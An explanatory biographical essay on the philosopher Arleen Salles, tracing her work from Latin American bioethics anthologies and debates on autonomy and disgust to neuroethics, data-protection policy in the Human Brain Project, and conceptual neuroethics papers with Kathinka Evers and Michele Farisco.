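# Arleen Salles: From Latin American Bioethics to Neuroethics at Uppsala and the Human Brain Project

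## Philosophical training and work in Latin American bioethics

Arleen Salles is a philosopher who works on the ethics of medicine and brain research. She spent the first part of her career in bioethics, much of it in and about Latin America. She then moved into neuroethics, with posts in Buenos Aires, at Uppsala University in Sweden and in the Human Brain Project, a European Union research project that combined neuroscience and computing from 2013 to 2023.

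Bioethics is the study of ethical questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences, such as whether a doctor may help a patient die, or who gets the kidney when two people need it. Neuroethics is the study of the ethical, social and philosophical questions that brain research and its uses raise, such as who may see the data from a brain implant, or what a scan can establish about a patient who cannot speak.

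Salles took her MA and PhD in philosophy at the State University of New York at Buffalo, according to *Arleen Salles*, a contributor page on Neuronline, a Society for Neuroscience website. The biographical note in *Bioethics* (2002), a collection she co-edited, lists her as teaching philosophy at Montclair State University in the United States and also on the master's programme in applied ethics at the University of Buenos Aires. Neither source gives dates for her studies, a thesis title or any earlier education. By 2009 she had moved to St John's University in New York, according to *Bioética*, a review by García Manrique (2009) of a later book of hers, but neither the note nor the review dates her moves. Her posts connected her to both the United States and Argentina, and she became known in these years for asking whether ideas established in one country were appropriate in the other.

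### The anthologies with Florencia Luna

Bioethics reached Latin America in the 1980s as a foreign concept, and many people there distrusted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bioethics in Latin America* attributes this to a clash between the region's Catholic, paternalistic medicine, in which the physician decided what was good for the patient, and a new discipline that seemed to carry the cultural and ethical assumptions of the United States. The chapter *Latin American perspectives* also treats the word "bioethics" and the ideas behind it as imports. Public debate over matters like abortion remained limited until the 1990s.

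Salles and Florencia Luna, a philosopher at the University of Buenos Aires, published their first anthology, *Decisiones de vida y muerte* ("Decisions of Life and Death"), in 1995. It covered euthanasia, abortion and other topics in medical ethics. *Bioética* (1998) added research and procreation, and its subtitle used the term "applied ethics" instead of the first book's "medical ethics". Sudamericana, in Buenos Aires, published both. In their third book together, *Bioética* (2008), Luna and Salles describe the first two as compilations of previously published articles, so the anthologies are better evidence of what the editors thought Spanish-speaking readers needed than of what they themselves believed. However, Salles wrote an introduction to reproductive freedom and its limits for the second anthology, and she returned to the subject ten years later.

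### Autonomy and Latin American culture

*Bioethics: Latin American Perspectives* (2002), which Salles edited with the Argentine ethicist María Julia Bertomeu, put ten essays by twelve Latin American thinkers into English for readers abroad. The essays cover the right to make decisions, access to health care, experiments on human subjects, and organ transplants. Salles wrote the opening essay, "Autonomy and Culture: The Case of Latin America".

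Autonomy here means a person's authority to make the decisions that shape her own life, including decisions about her body and her treatment. Salles attacks the argument that because respect for individual autonomy is a North American attitude, foreign to Latin America, nobody can properly appeal to autonomy when arguing about moral questions there. If this argument holds, a doctor in Buenos Aires who hides a cancer diagnosis from a patient and settles the treatment with her family has not wronged her, or at least not in the way she would have been wronged by the standards of an American textbook.

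Gomila, in *De la filosofía social a la bioética* (2002), a review in *Análisis Filosófico*, reports that Salles considers and rejects the arguments that autonomy is foreign to Latin American cultures. Verhaegh, in *Bioethics* (2003), a review of the same book, reads her essay as denying the cultural premise itself. She holds, on this reading, that Latin American cultures fundamentally respect individual autonomy as North American ones do. Both reviewers report her conclusion but not her reasoning. Her position can still be judged against what else is known about the region.

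The premise looks weak as a generalisation. Latin American feminists have long argued for access to abortion on the grounds that a woman has authority over her own body, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, and they did so in local movements against local laws. Among the other contributors to the 2002 book, Margarita Valdés, writing on Mexico, and María Victoria Costa and Susana Sommer, writing on Argentina, defend legal abortion and contraception partly on grounds of individual liberty, and Martín Farrell defends euthanasia on grounds of autonomy alone. Verhaegh finds the case for autonomy convincing when Salles's essay is read alongside these. However, a dozen academic philosophers are arguably a poor guide to what patients in the region care about.

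But the inference fails even if the premise is true. Most people in a country might prefer to leave medical decisions to their families, but a woman there who wants to know her own diagnosis could still have a claim to hear it. Denying her that claim requires a further premise, that the prevailing view in a culture determines what each of its members is owed. This is much harder to believe than the observation about the culture, and it would also have ruled out every reform that began as a minority opinion.

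Poverty and lack of schooling pose a more serious difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a small 2006 study by Verástegui of informed consent at a large Mexican cancer centre, where 83% of the patients lived in poverty and 31% were illiterate. The consent forms averaged 14 pages, and 49% of the patients found them hard to understand. Some bioethicists in the region, among them Miguel Kottow and Volnei Garrafa, oppose clinical research on such patients because of conditions like these. Luna responds by distinguishing understanding from freedom. Videos, comprehension tests and one-to-one conversation can do a lot to improve a patient's understanding, but they don't make the choice free for someone who joins a trial because it is the only treatment on offer.

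This limits Salles's thesis but does not refute it. People who lack the means to exercise autonomy may still value it, and their lack is, if anything, a reason to supply the means. Costa took a similar position in the 2008 book, arguing that doctors must still seek consent when money and staff are short and when doctor and patient come from different cultures.

The two reviewers disagree about what kind of book Salles and Bertomeu produced. Gomila sees social criticism as its strength. He argues that the contributors use the same philosophical methods as anyone else, and that their perspective is Latin American because they begin from the problems of their own societies: mass poverty, and laws on abortion, contraception and euthanasia taken directly from Catholic doctrine. He warns against uncritically importing the debates of the English-speaking world, because they address different conditions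 and obscure local ones. He also notes that nine of the twelve authors are women, in a mostly male profession.

According to Verhaegh, the book's liberal framework did come from abroad. Most of the essays start from John Rawls, the American philosopher who built a theory of justice on the idea of free and equal persons, and several add the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who ask what people are actually able to do and be. He doesn't object to the framework itself, but he complains that the book calls for rights to health care with almost nothing on who will pay for it, that its treatment of abortion lacks depth, and that it includes no avowedly Catholic author.

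The last complaint applies to Salles's own essay. Catholic bioethics in the region often draws on personalism, which holds that every human being is a person with inherent dignity from conception and gives weight to solidarity and the common good. It is the obvious rival to an ethics based on autonomy. Valdés's chapter does examine the Church's arguments on abortion and contraception, but from a critic's position. Salles's argument that autonomy has a place in Latin America would have been stronger if it had addressed this rival, the most established one in the region.

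### Principlism and its rivals

*Bioética: nuevas reflexiones sobre debates clásicos* ("Bioethics: New Reflections on Classic Debates"), Salles's 479-page book with Luna from 2008, was their first joint work to consist entirely of original chapters. Luna and Salles each wrote five chapters, and Costa, Sommer and Graciela Vidiella wrote the rest. In the two theoretical chapters that open the book, Luna covers the classic theories and principlism, and Salles covers the alternatives.

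Principlism is the method of the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who judge cases in bioethics by four principles: respecting the patient's own decisions (autonomy), doing the patient good (beneficence), doing no harm (non-maleficence), and sharing benefits and burdens fairly (justice). No principle always takes priority. When a patient refuses a transfusion that would save his life, autonomy conflicts with beneficence, and whoever is deciding has to work out what each principle requires in this situation and which weighs more. Luna's chapter traces the theory through the successive editions of Beauchamp and Childress's book, partly to distinguish it from the crude checklist version that had become popular.

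Salles reviews six approaches that doubt whether principles can do this work:

- Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do.
- Communitarianism starts from the shared values of a community, where liberal theory starts from the individual.
- Narrative ethics reads a decision as part of the story of a life.
- Casuistry compares a new case with settled ones and reasons by analogy, much as a judge does with precedents.
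- The ethics of care looks at relationships and at who depends on whom.
- Feminist ethics asks how a practice affects women and who holds power in it.

Luna and Salles write in their introduction that the six approaches share a strong particularist element. Particularism is the view that moral judgment depends on the features of each case and that no set of general rules can fully capture it. Particularists reject the deductive picture of moral reasoning, in which one derives a verdict from a principle and the facts. The six approaches are not equally particularist. Casuistry fits the description well, but a feminist who holds that the subordination of women is wrong is making a quite general claim, and needs the details of a case mainly to see where the wrong lies. Principlism is not purely deductive either, since weighing one principle against another takes judgment, so the two camps are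 closer than their separate chapters suggest.

Salles's chapter on abortion shows the shift in practice. She objects that people have conceived the debate narrowly, as a contest between the rights of the fetus and the rights of the woman, and have neglected everything else. She begins with the traditional positions. Conservatives hold that the fetus has a right to life from conception. Liberals deny that it has one, or hold that the woman's claim outweighs it. Moderates let the answer vary with the stage of the pregnancy or the reason for ending it. Appealing to principles does not settle the dispute. Autonomy supports the woman's claim, but non-maleficence supports the fetus's claim only if the fetus is the kind of being one can wrong, which is what the parties already disagree about.

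The chapter then turns to considerations that had only begun to receive attention, and ends with the ethics of different public policies. The approaches in her theoretical chapter suggest what some of those considerations might be. Philosophers had by then been applying virtue theory to abortion for about two decades. They asked whether a given decision was callous or responsible, and the answer may differ for two women with the same rights. An ethics of care would consider the children a woman already has. A feminist would ask how the law affects women who will end their pregnancies anyway.

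That last question matters especially in Latin America. Between 2010 and 2014, after the book came out, only about one in four abortions in Latin America and the Caribbean was safe, according to Guttmacher Institute figures cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and complications from abortion accounted for 10% of maternal deaths. Wealthy women could pay a private doctor for a safe but equally illegal procedure. These facts bear on what a criminal law achieves, a separate question that debates about rights tend to obscure. They do not refute opponents of abortion who believe that the fetus is a person with a right to life.

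García Manrique, a legal philosopher at the University of Barcelona, recommended the book as a small encyclopedia of the field, but he thought that it, including its theoretical part, contained more description of theories than argument for a position. He would have liked a closer analysis of principlism, in particular of whether beneficence and non-maleficence are really two principles and whether all four principles belong on the same level. His criticism applies more to Salles than to her co-author, Luna. He lists all four of Salles's chapters on practical problems (the doctor–patient relationship, contraception, abortion and cloning) as mainly exposition, while he counts Luna's chapter on assisted suicide among those that take a definite stand.

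The opening of the contraception chapter supports his assessment. Salles presents a religious view that contraception is wrong because it is unnatural, alongside a view that there is little basis for distinguishing natural from unnatural acts, and she traces the dispute to their different metaphysical assumptions. She is just as even-handed about recent contraceptive technology's focus on women, noting that it gives them more control over their lives but also leaves them with the risks and the responsibility.

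Although a textbook has reasons to be even-handed, Luna and Salles's sympathies are easy to find. García Manrique calls the book secular and progressive, feminist, and "communitarian" in the sense that it treats bioethical problems as political ones that belong to a whole society. He thinks it thereby avoids liberal theory's short-sighted neglect of the public side of these problems. Six years earlier, Verhaegh had found a thoroughly liberal framework in their book with Bertomeu. Part of the difference comes from the contributors, but Luna and Salles say they hope the later book reflects how their own ideas have evolved. They add that the newer approaches have not superseded the older ones, and that a person's right to make her own medical decisions remains as pressing a question as ever.

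### Disgust and moral judgment

If rules cannot settle a case, something else must identify the features that matter, and emotion is a natural candidate. Salles was working on emotion in ethics well before she turned to neuroethics. The 2002 note in *Bioethics* lists emotions in ethical theory, cloning, and "particularism and emotions in bioethics" as the themes of her recent publications, without giving titles. The fullest statement of her view from around this time is *Sobre el asco en la moralidad* ("On Disgust in Morality"), which she submitted to the Mexican journal *Diánoia* in February 2009 and published in 2010. By then she listed her affiliation as the Centro de Investigaciones Filosóficas, the Buenos Aires research centre where she would direct a neuroethics programme.

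The article starts with cloning. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, had argued in 1997 that the repugnance people feel at the idea expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Martha Nussbaum, by contrast, held that disgust is a deeply suspect guide in law and public life. Salles defends a limited moral role for disgust against Nussbaum without endorsing Kass's position.

Nussbaum first objects that disgust is unreliable. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues had shown that it spreads by association; most people, for example, refuse chocolate shaped like faeces. People have felt disgust merely from being near someone with a disability, and whole groups have suffered degrading treatment once others learned to associate them with filth. Salles accepts this but points out that anger is unreliable too. It spreads through crowds, often has no basis in fact, and does great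 harm, yet Nussbaum counts it as a legitimate moral emotion. Salles argues that anyone who wants to show that disgust is never appropriate has to start with the cases where it looks justified, such as disgust at deliberate cruelty.

Nussbaum also holds that disgust is useless. She argues that nobody needs it to learn that murder is wrong, and that it makes people turn away when they ought to act because it is fundamentally an attempt to escape our own animal, mortal bodies. Salles replies that Nussbaum has not shown that disgust is always such an attempt, and that revulsion at an atrocity may instead push a person to examine her own values.

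The objection Salles takes most seriously is Nussbaum's claim that disgust threatens the equal dignity of persons. Nussbaum says that anger at a bad act is compatible with respect for the person who did it, whereas disgust involves wanting the person gone. Salles answers that every morality, including liberal morality, ranks conduct and character, and that judging people by what they chose to do can be a way of respecting them as agents. The judgment also does not imply that the person making it is perfect, since a habitual liar can know her own fault and still be disgusted by a sadist. Salles adds that "dignity" is too unclear to support Nussbaum's argument, because Kass also appeals to it but means something different.

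This is her weakest reply, I think it is fair to say of an otherwise careful paper.

Her argument shows that a liberal may rank people's conduct, and even their characters. But disgust also involves seeing its object as contaminating, and the argument about ranking doesn't show that a person can be contaminating. Her particularist conclusion is still modest enough to survive this gap. She claims only that nobody has shown disgust to be illegitimate in every case, and that nobody should presume it legitimate in any given case.

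It also offers Kass little support, since the cases in which Salles finds disgust fitting are cruelty, sadism and extreme injustice, which have victims. Rozin and his colleagues had found that people tend to respond to violations of rights with anger and to violations of a sacred or natural order with disgust. Salles suspects that this association between disgust and the sacred has kept liberals from seeing any use for the emotion. She wants to separate the two and ask what disgust could do in a morality concerned with harm and rights. *Acerca del valor adaptativo del asco moralizado* (2014), an article in the Colombian journal *Ideas y Valores*, started from her paper and interpreted the problem in evolutionary terms. In its account, the value judgments that disgust promotes correspond to different adaptive strategies, which in turn correspond to liberal and conservative moral positions.

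## Neuroethics posts in Buenos Aires, Uppsala and the Human Brain Project

In her paper on disgust, Salles had used psychologists' experiments to test a claim about morality. Neuroethics required the same skill, applied to brain research. She took it up at the Centro de Investigaciones Filosóficas (CIF), where she became director of a neuroethics programme whose starting year is uncertain. By about 2014 she was running the programme while also working as a full professor of philosophy at the Universidad Argentina de la Empresa and a visiting professor in the architecture school of the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, both in Buenos Aires, and as an adjunct professor at Weill Cornell Medical College in New York.

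As she had with bioethics, Salles asked how neuroethics, a field that developed mostly in English, would fare in Latin America. "Neuroethics in a 'Psy' World" (2014) examined Argentina, where psychoanalysis has an unusually strong influence on how people think about the mind. A Human Brain Project bibliography (2023) lists a later chapter of hers on the development of neuroethics in Argentina. It also lists *La vida social del cerebro* ("The Social Life of the Brain"), a book she edited with the Uppsala philosopher Kathinka Evers and published in Mexico in 2014. The book came early in a collaboration that shaped the next decade of her career.

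### Brain studies of men and women

*Las diferencias sexuales y la discusión neuroética* ("Sex Differences and the Neuroethical Debate"), an article by Salles (2014) in the Mexican journal *Debate Feminista*, starts from a distinction that the philosopher Adina Roskies drew in 2002 between the ethics of neuroscience and the neuroscience of ethics. The ethics of neuroscience covers how scientists should conduct brain research and how its results may affect society. The neuroscience of ethics studies what happens in the brain when people make moral decisions.

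Much of the ethics of neuroscience is familiar from bioethics. A scan of a healthy volunteer may unexpectedly show early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and the researcher then has to decide whether to tell her. Geneticists had already faced that problem. Salles writes that neuroethics gets its distinct character from the neuroscience of ethics, because it bears on free will, personal identity and what a person is.

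Research on sex differences raises both kinds of question. Salles cites studies that report differences between men and women in the hippocampus and amygdala, in language, and in spatial tasks. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen attributes such differences partly to testosterone levels before birth, which he thinks tend to orient women's brains to empathy and men's to systems. The researcher Doreen Kimura holds that hormones organise male and female brains differently from the start.

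Salles gives several reasons for caution. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging, records changes in blood flow rather than neurons firing. Blood flow rises where neurons are active because they cannot store the nutrients they need. Researchers have to choose the tasks, compare the flow between regions and decide what a difference means, and their assumptions can influence each step. Studies that find a sex difference are also easier to publish than those that find none.

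A further reason is plasticity, the brain's capacity to change with experience. According to the neuroscientist Catherine Vidal, only a tenth of a person's neurons are connected at birth, and family, schooling and culture shape the connections that form later. A difference between adult men and women may therefore reflect how they have lived, though plasticity shows only that experience could have produced the difference, not that it did. Vidal accepts biological differences between the sexes in the control of reproduction but denies that they extend to cognition at all. Salles reports this view but concludes from plasticity only that the differences, if they exist, need not be wholly innate.

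Cordelia Fine, who coined the term "neurosexism" for brain science that reinforces sexual stereotypes, argues that such studies can harm women even when their findings are false. In her account, women who read that their brains suit them to some pursuits and not others gradually adjust their interests to match, and later studies detect the change. If Fine is right, a scan of adults cannot by itself show what caused a difference, since earlier science may be among the causes.

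Salles's most original point concerns moral reasoning. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene had linked judgments based on rules and duties to automatic emotional responses, and judgments that aim at the best consequences to abstract reasoning and self-control. Salles asks whether women should therefore tend to judge by rules if they show more activity in emotional areas of the brain. She also asks whether women find it easier to be moral if morality rests mainly on empathy and Baron-Cohen is right about women's brains. She answers neither question, and notes that hardly anyone in neuroethics was discussing them. The answer to both is probably no. Activity in an emotional area in response to some stimulus is weak evidence of how a person will judge a dilemma. One inference also disparages women while the other flatters them, which suggests that both depend much more on the moral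 theory than on the scans.

Salles thinks the field needs a feminist neuroethics in one sense, because discussions of neuroscience still tend to overlook matters that seriously harm women. But she objects to the label because it implies that neuroethics could legitimately ignore how women are treated, and she thinks any adequate ethics has to examine that.

She is equally firm that feminists shouldn't turn against the science. Biomedical researchers have often taken men as representative of the species, so abandoning research on sex differences could leave women worse off. Studying these differences to treat postpartum depression is very different from looking for them only to justify inequality. Few scientists set out to justify inequality, but others can use their results to stigmatise women, homosexuals, the poor or the mentally ill, a point Salles credits to María Julia Bertomeu, her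 co-editor on the 2002 bioethics book. She asks scientists to state the limits of their studies and the assumptions behind their interpretations. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part, explaining those limits to the public, to others. She also observes that the public mostly learns about neuroscience from journalists who know little about how scientists produce it.

### The debate with Agustín Ibáñez

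Salles gave her view of the relation between philosophy and brain science in *¿Las neurociencias amenazan a la filosofía?* ("Do the Neurosciences Threaten Philosophy?"), a joint interview with the Argentine neuroscientist Agustín Ibáñez in the Buenos Aires newspaper La Nación. The two agreed on most things, although the newspaper presented the interview as a confrontation.

Salles distinguished describing how people think from establishing how they ought to act. Neuroscience contributes to the description, which constrains ethics. If emotion turns out to be involved in every decision, a theory that grounds morality in reason alone starts from an incomplete account of how people decide. It also makes little sense to propose values that people cannot live up to. But a brain scan cannot identify a good person, and even proof that people are naturally inclined to help one another would not settle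 the moral question, because they can be inclined to help someone they ought not to help. Ibáñez gave an example from his own field. Oxytocin, a hormone that promotes attachment, encourages people to favour members of their own group and can also make them more aggressive towards outsiders.

He was, if anything, harder on neuroscience than she was. He warned that some findings may never replicate, and said that researchers' fascination with their "toy", the technology, can keep them from seeing conceptual problems. Salles described her work in the Human Brain Project as a remedy for this. Scientists there talked about simulating a brain, and even consciousness, so somebody had to ask what "simulate" and "consciousness" meant.

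### Ethics inside the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project (HBP) ran for ten years with more than 100 partner organisations and a core budget of over €400 million, according to Stahl and Bitsch (2023), in *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*. Its neuroscientists and computer scientists worked on brain atlases, simulations, robotics and data sharing. Neuroscientists including Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent criticised its direction early on, setting off a long public debate. The project reformed its leadership and concentrated on building a computing infrastructure for brain research, which became EBRAINS. By 2019 its researchers were describing simulation more modestly, and Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The Human Brain Project* that it was a central strategy but could not decode the brain's complexity alone.

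Ethics was part of the plan before the project started. In their preface to *Ethics and Society in Brain Research*, an anthology edited by Bitsch (2023), Evers and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux trace its inclusion to a 2011 meeting in Paris, which Changeux chaired. The two became the first leaders of the Ethics and Society subproject, and Evers also led the HBP's research in philosophy and neuroethics. Salles and colleagues put the subproject's share of the overall budget at about 4.5%, while the Human Brain Project bibliography gives about 5%. On a budget of €400 million, 4.5% would be €18 million.

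The subproject followed responsible research and innovation (RRI), a European policy that builds foresight, ethical reflection and public engagement into research projects. Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, explain the version that the HBP used, which has four parts: anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. A team building a robot that runs on a model of the brain, for example, would try to foresee military uses, question its own assumptions, consult people outside the laboratory, and change its plans in response. Four groups divided the work:

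- The foresight group, at King's College London, developed scenarios of what the research might lead to.
- The philosophy and neuroethics group, under Evers at Uppsala, examined the concepts that the scientists were using.
- The public engagement group, at the Danish Board of Technology, organised meetings with citizens and other interested parties.
- Ethics support, under Bernd Stahl at De Montfort University in Leicester, helped researchers to identify ethical problems and comply with the rules.

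Salles worked in the Uppsala group at the university's Centre for Research Ethics and Bioethics (CRB). Her colleagues there included Michele Farisco, an Italian philosopher who completed a doctorate on disorders of consciousness at Uppsala in 2019. He, Evers and Salles wrote papers together as part of this group.

Salles was a researcher in the HBP's ethics programme by the middle of the decade. She probably joined in 2014 or soon after, but the exact year is uncertain. The project's bibliography includes her 2014 volume with Evers, but it also includes work from as early as 2010, so the listing is weak evidence of when she joined. It is also unclear when she started at the CRB, though by 2017 she was working for the project from Uppsala. She kept her affiliation in Buenos Aires, and in 2019 still listed both the CRB and the CIF.

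Her responsibilities grew in April 2020, when the HBP replaced its twelve subprojects with nine work packages. Bitsch, of the Danish Board of Technology, led the work package on RRI. Salles became its deputy leader and also led one of its tasks, Neuroethics and Engagement. Bitsch and Salles write in the Bitsch anthology that they mainly aimed in this last phase to carry the project's ethical procedures into EBRAINS. CPDP, a conference series on privacy and data protection, lists the same roles for her and describes her as a senior researcher at the CRB until 2023.

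### The opinion on data protection

The ethics team published three joint documents, called Opinions, on data protection, on military and security uses of brain research, and on artificial intelligence. Salles co-authored all three and was first author of the one on data protection, published in 2017. Her co-authors on that Opinion included Stahl, two members of the project's external Ethics Advisory Board, and the head of its neuroinformatics platform. Salles had published a chapter on brain imaging and privacy in 2016.

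The Human Brain Project (HBP) wanted to combine brain data from hospitals and laboratories across Europe and keep them for years. Sharing patients' scans and records more widely lets researchers learn more from them but makes it harder to protect the patients. The HBP's *Opinion and Action Plan on Data Protection and Privacy* starts from the position that obeying the law is not enough, because people may have reasonable privacy concerns that no regulation covers. Salles and her co-authors also analysed contested ideas such as "brain privacy", reviewed the history of European data law, and summarised what the public thought.

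The project had put the question to members of the public in February 2016. The Human Brain Project's *Citizen meeting* page lists discussions in Austria, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. A newsletter from the Human Brain Project (2017) reports 123 participants, only eight of them in Sweden. That is enough people to identify the kinds of worries citizens have, but far too few to measure how common each worry is or to compare countries reliably.

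The Opinion recommended that the HBP build data protection into the bodies that govern its data, and that its engineers design for privacy from the start instead of adding protections later. It also called for tools to manage privacy and measures to promote trust and transparency. Its most technical recommendation was to anonymise data using a privacy model, a formal standard that a dataset has to meet. Under one well-known model, *k*-anonymity, every record must share its identifying details, such as age, sex and postcode, with at least *k* − 1 others. If *k* is 10, someone who knows those details about a patient can narrow the search to no fewer than ten records. Deleting names doesn't guarantee this, because an unusual combination of age and postcode may point to one person.

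Fothergill, Knight and colleagues (2019) report in *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data* that the document led the project to set up a Data Governance Working Group, which wrote the project's data policy, and to appoint a Data Protection Officer. They use the Medical Informatics Platform, a system for sharing medical data, as an example. Before a study of patients joined the project, ethics staff collected its consent forms and local ethics approvals, and the Data Protection Officer reviewed how the team handled personal data. The data had to be fully anonymous before they went onto the platform. When data arrived for storage on the project's platforms, a second team compared the paperwork with the earlier record and raised any discrepancies with the researchers.

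The Opinion was probably not the only reason for these changes. Fothergill and colleagues acknowledge that the need to comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which came into force in 2018, also drove them. They also leave some problems unresolved. Datasets that pass through several institutions can lose the records of how researchers first obtained consent, and an ethics approval from outside the EU may not guarantee the same protection as one from inside it.

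### Could the ethics team influence the project?

Salles told La Nación that some people say neuroethics only legitimises neuroscience. She flatly rejected this, and described what the field covers and why it has to work across disciplines. Her description is fair, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Philosophers can ask excellent questions about a project and still serve mainly to reassure its funders if the project does nothing differently as a result.

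The ethics team generally answered that working inside the HBP gave it more influence than outside review would. *Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019) describes complaints that researchers see ordinary ethics committees as "ethics police", learn to tick the boxes, and then treat ethics as somebody else's job. It proposes a continuing dialogue between ethicists and scientists instead. In 2020 the HBP dissolved the Ethics and Society subproject and placed some of its philosophers and ethicists in the scientific work packages. Evers and Bitsch, writing in the Human Brain Project bibliography, called this a sign of success.

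The new data protection arrangements are the best evidence for this answer. But Fothergill and colleagues, who report on the arrangements, also worked on them, and admit that their position may have led them to censor themselves. They describe structures and conversations at length but give no example of a study that the checks stopped or redesigned. They also warn that short deadlines and competing priorities could stifle new solutions.

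To their credit, Bitsch and Salles included other doubts in their anthology. Former members of the Ethics Advisory Board recall that their mandate was unclear. René von Schomberg, a leading theorist of RRI, thinks the HBP contributed to responsible brain research but has yet to address responsible innovation, meaning what becomes of the technologies afterwards. Stahl, who was closer to the work, criticizes an early decision. The team rejected a "laundry list" of the ethical issues it expected because it feared having to predict an endless number of them, and it relied on procedures for handling whatever came up. The EU's reviewers kept asking what the issues were. Stahl says he would now argue more strongly for the list, because most of the issues turned out to be familiar ones.

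The work's future after 2023 was even less secure. Stahl and Bitsch report that the EU's funding call for EBRAINS gave very little attention to ethical and social questions and did not mention RRI. The team left behind an ethics toolkit and plans for an EBRAINS ethics committee, but Stahl and Bitsch doubt that a toolkit can have much effect unless an institution pays people to maintain it and gives researchers a reason to use it.

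## Papers with Kathinka Evers and Michele Farisco on concepts, brains and AI

As well as working on committees and data policies in the HBP, Salles wrote a series of papers with Evers and Farisco on a more basic problem. Neuroscientists and ethicists share many words, such as "consciousness" and "identity", but don't always mean the same things by them. The three argued that somebody has to clarify these meanings before drawing ethical conclusions from the science.

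### Three kinds of neuroethics

In "Neuroethics: A Conceptual Approach", which appeared in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in 2018, they divided the field into three:

- Neurobioethics applies ethical theory to the practical problems of brain research, much as bioethics does in medicine. It would ask, for example, whether an employer may demand data from a headset that tracks attention.
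- Empirical neuroethics uses findings about the brain to inform questions about morality, such as how people reason when they face a dilemma.
- Conceptual neuroethics analyses the concepts that link brain science to ethics.

Neurobioethics and empirical neuroethics roughly match the two halves of Roskies's 2002 distinction, so the three were adding the conceptual kind. They defended a version that Evers had been developing since 2007, called "fundamental neuroethics". It examines how neuroscientists arrive at their knowledge, what they assume along the way, and why facts about the brain should matter to ethical questions. In *Neuroethics*, a 2018 blog post, Salles, Evers and Farisco objected that people by default treat the field as another type of applied ethics, dominated by Western bioethics. The labels may not matter much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion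 of neuroethics, whether the branches of the field form a natural kind is beside the point, because many of its ethical questions require an understanding of the science.

Consciousness is a good test of the approach. Clinicians distinguish wakefulness, or being alert, from awareness, or being conscious of something. After a severe brain injury, a patient may be awake but show no awareness. The three write in *Neuroethics and Philosophy in Responsible Research and Innovation* (2018) that resources and research often go only to patients who show some residual awareness. This practice assumes that a patient without awareness has no consciousness that matters.

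Farisco and other colleagues had recently challenged the assumption with their intrinsic consciousness theory. It starts from the brain's spontaneous activity, which continues without outside stimulus. Through this activity, the brain models its surroundings and evaluates them against its own needs. The theory identifies this activity with consciousness at a very basic level, even if the person is not aware of it. If so, an unresponsive patient could still have abilities and needs that count morally.

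The example shows that conceptual work can leave practical questions unanswered. Someone deciding how to treat this patient mainly wants to know whether she can suffer, and according to the theory, her brain activity only possibly involves some basic feeling. If it involves none, calling it consciousness gives no new reason to treat her differently. The theory also has many competitors, as the three acknowledge, so a hospital could not safely base a policy on it. But they do show that current practice depends on a contestable definition, and that failing to detect awareness does not establish that nothing is there.

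One objection is that this conceptual work delays practical guidance. The patient's family needs an answer this week, but philosophers have disagreed about consciousness for centuries. In *Two problematic foundations of neuroethics and pragmatist reconstructions*, published in the same issue, Racine and Sample (2018) prefer a neuroethics dedicated to resolving the problems that neurological and psychiatric conditions create. The Brazilian philosopher Darlei Dall'Agnol wants the whole field to become neurobioethics and to start from principles such as respect for persons and social justice.

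The complaint is fair for some problems. The HBP could protect patients' records without settling what "brain privacy" means, because a dataset can be checked against the *k*-anonymity standard under any definition. But allocating care according to consciousness requires some concept of it, and a hospital that skips the analysis adopts whatever definition is built into its tests. As in the abortion debate, Dall'Agnol's principles do not establish which beings one can wrong. Doctors can still act on provisional rules, for instance by giving pain relief to unresponsive patients in case they feel pain. The conceptual approach allows this, though Salles, Evers and Farisco give little advice on how to choose such rules.

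### What philosophers add to compliance review

Most of the 2018 paper on RRI is about the place of philosophy in the HBP. RRI requires scientists to be "reflexive", which means examining the assumptions and purposes behind their own work. Salles and colleagues observe that others had written less about this requirement than about foresight or public engagement. Social scientists can help by finding the social values hidden in a research question. The three argue that philosophers can examine the scientific concepts and ask which interpretations the data support.

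A compliance review only checks that researchers have consent, protect their data and follow the law. Salles, Evers and Farisco complain that people often reduce philosophy to a tool for this kind of work, a stock of ethical theories to apply mechanically once the scientists have finished.

Their best example is research on poverty. Neuroscientists study how a lack of food, shelter, schooling or health care affects the developing brain. An ethics committee could find the consent forms impeccable and approve such a study without asking whether the differences it finds are deficits or adaptations. A child who is always alert to danger might do badly on a school attention test but be well adapted to a violent street. Calling the difference a "deficit" places the fault in the child and can deepen the stigma of being poor. Salles and colleagues also want researchers to explain what they mean by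 calling an effect of poverty "reversible", and to say whether their findings favour explanations that blame poor people or social conditions.

They are less careful about juvenile crime. They cite research in which synchrony between brain signals, an indicator of cognitive performance, rises until early adolescence, falls along with performance in late adolescence, and then reorganises. They conclude that punishing minors as adults may be ineffective and is arguably a breach of human rights. But Salles herself had told La Nación that facts about the brain do not settle moral questions. Their argument needs a premise they do not supply, about how much self-control a person must have to deserve an adult's punishment. They also describe adolescence as a "crisis" without asking whether the change is a deficit or an adaptation.

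None of the paper's cases shows an HBP team redesigning a study because a philosopher questioned a concept. Stahl and colleagues, who were also dissatisfied with ordinary ethics review, based their alternative on discourse ethics, in which people justify a norm by discussing it openly with those it affects. The two proposals would work better together, because people in a dialogue can agree while sharing a confused idea, and a philosopher working alone can clarify a concept that no scientist goes on to use.

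### Human nature

Salles's 2021 chapter "Humanness: some neuroethical reflections" addresses the fear that neurotechnology could make people less human. Some patients who receive deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to regulate brain activity, say they feel like robots, and such reports add to this fear. Her Uppsala colleague Pär Segerdahl summarised the chapter on The Ethics Blog (2021), the CRB's research blog.

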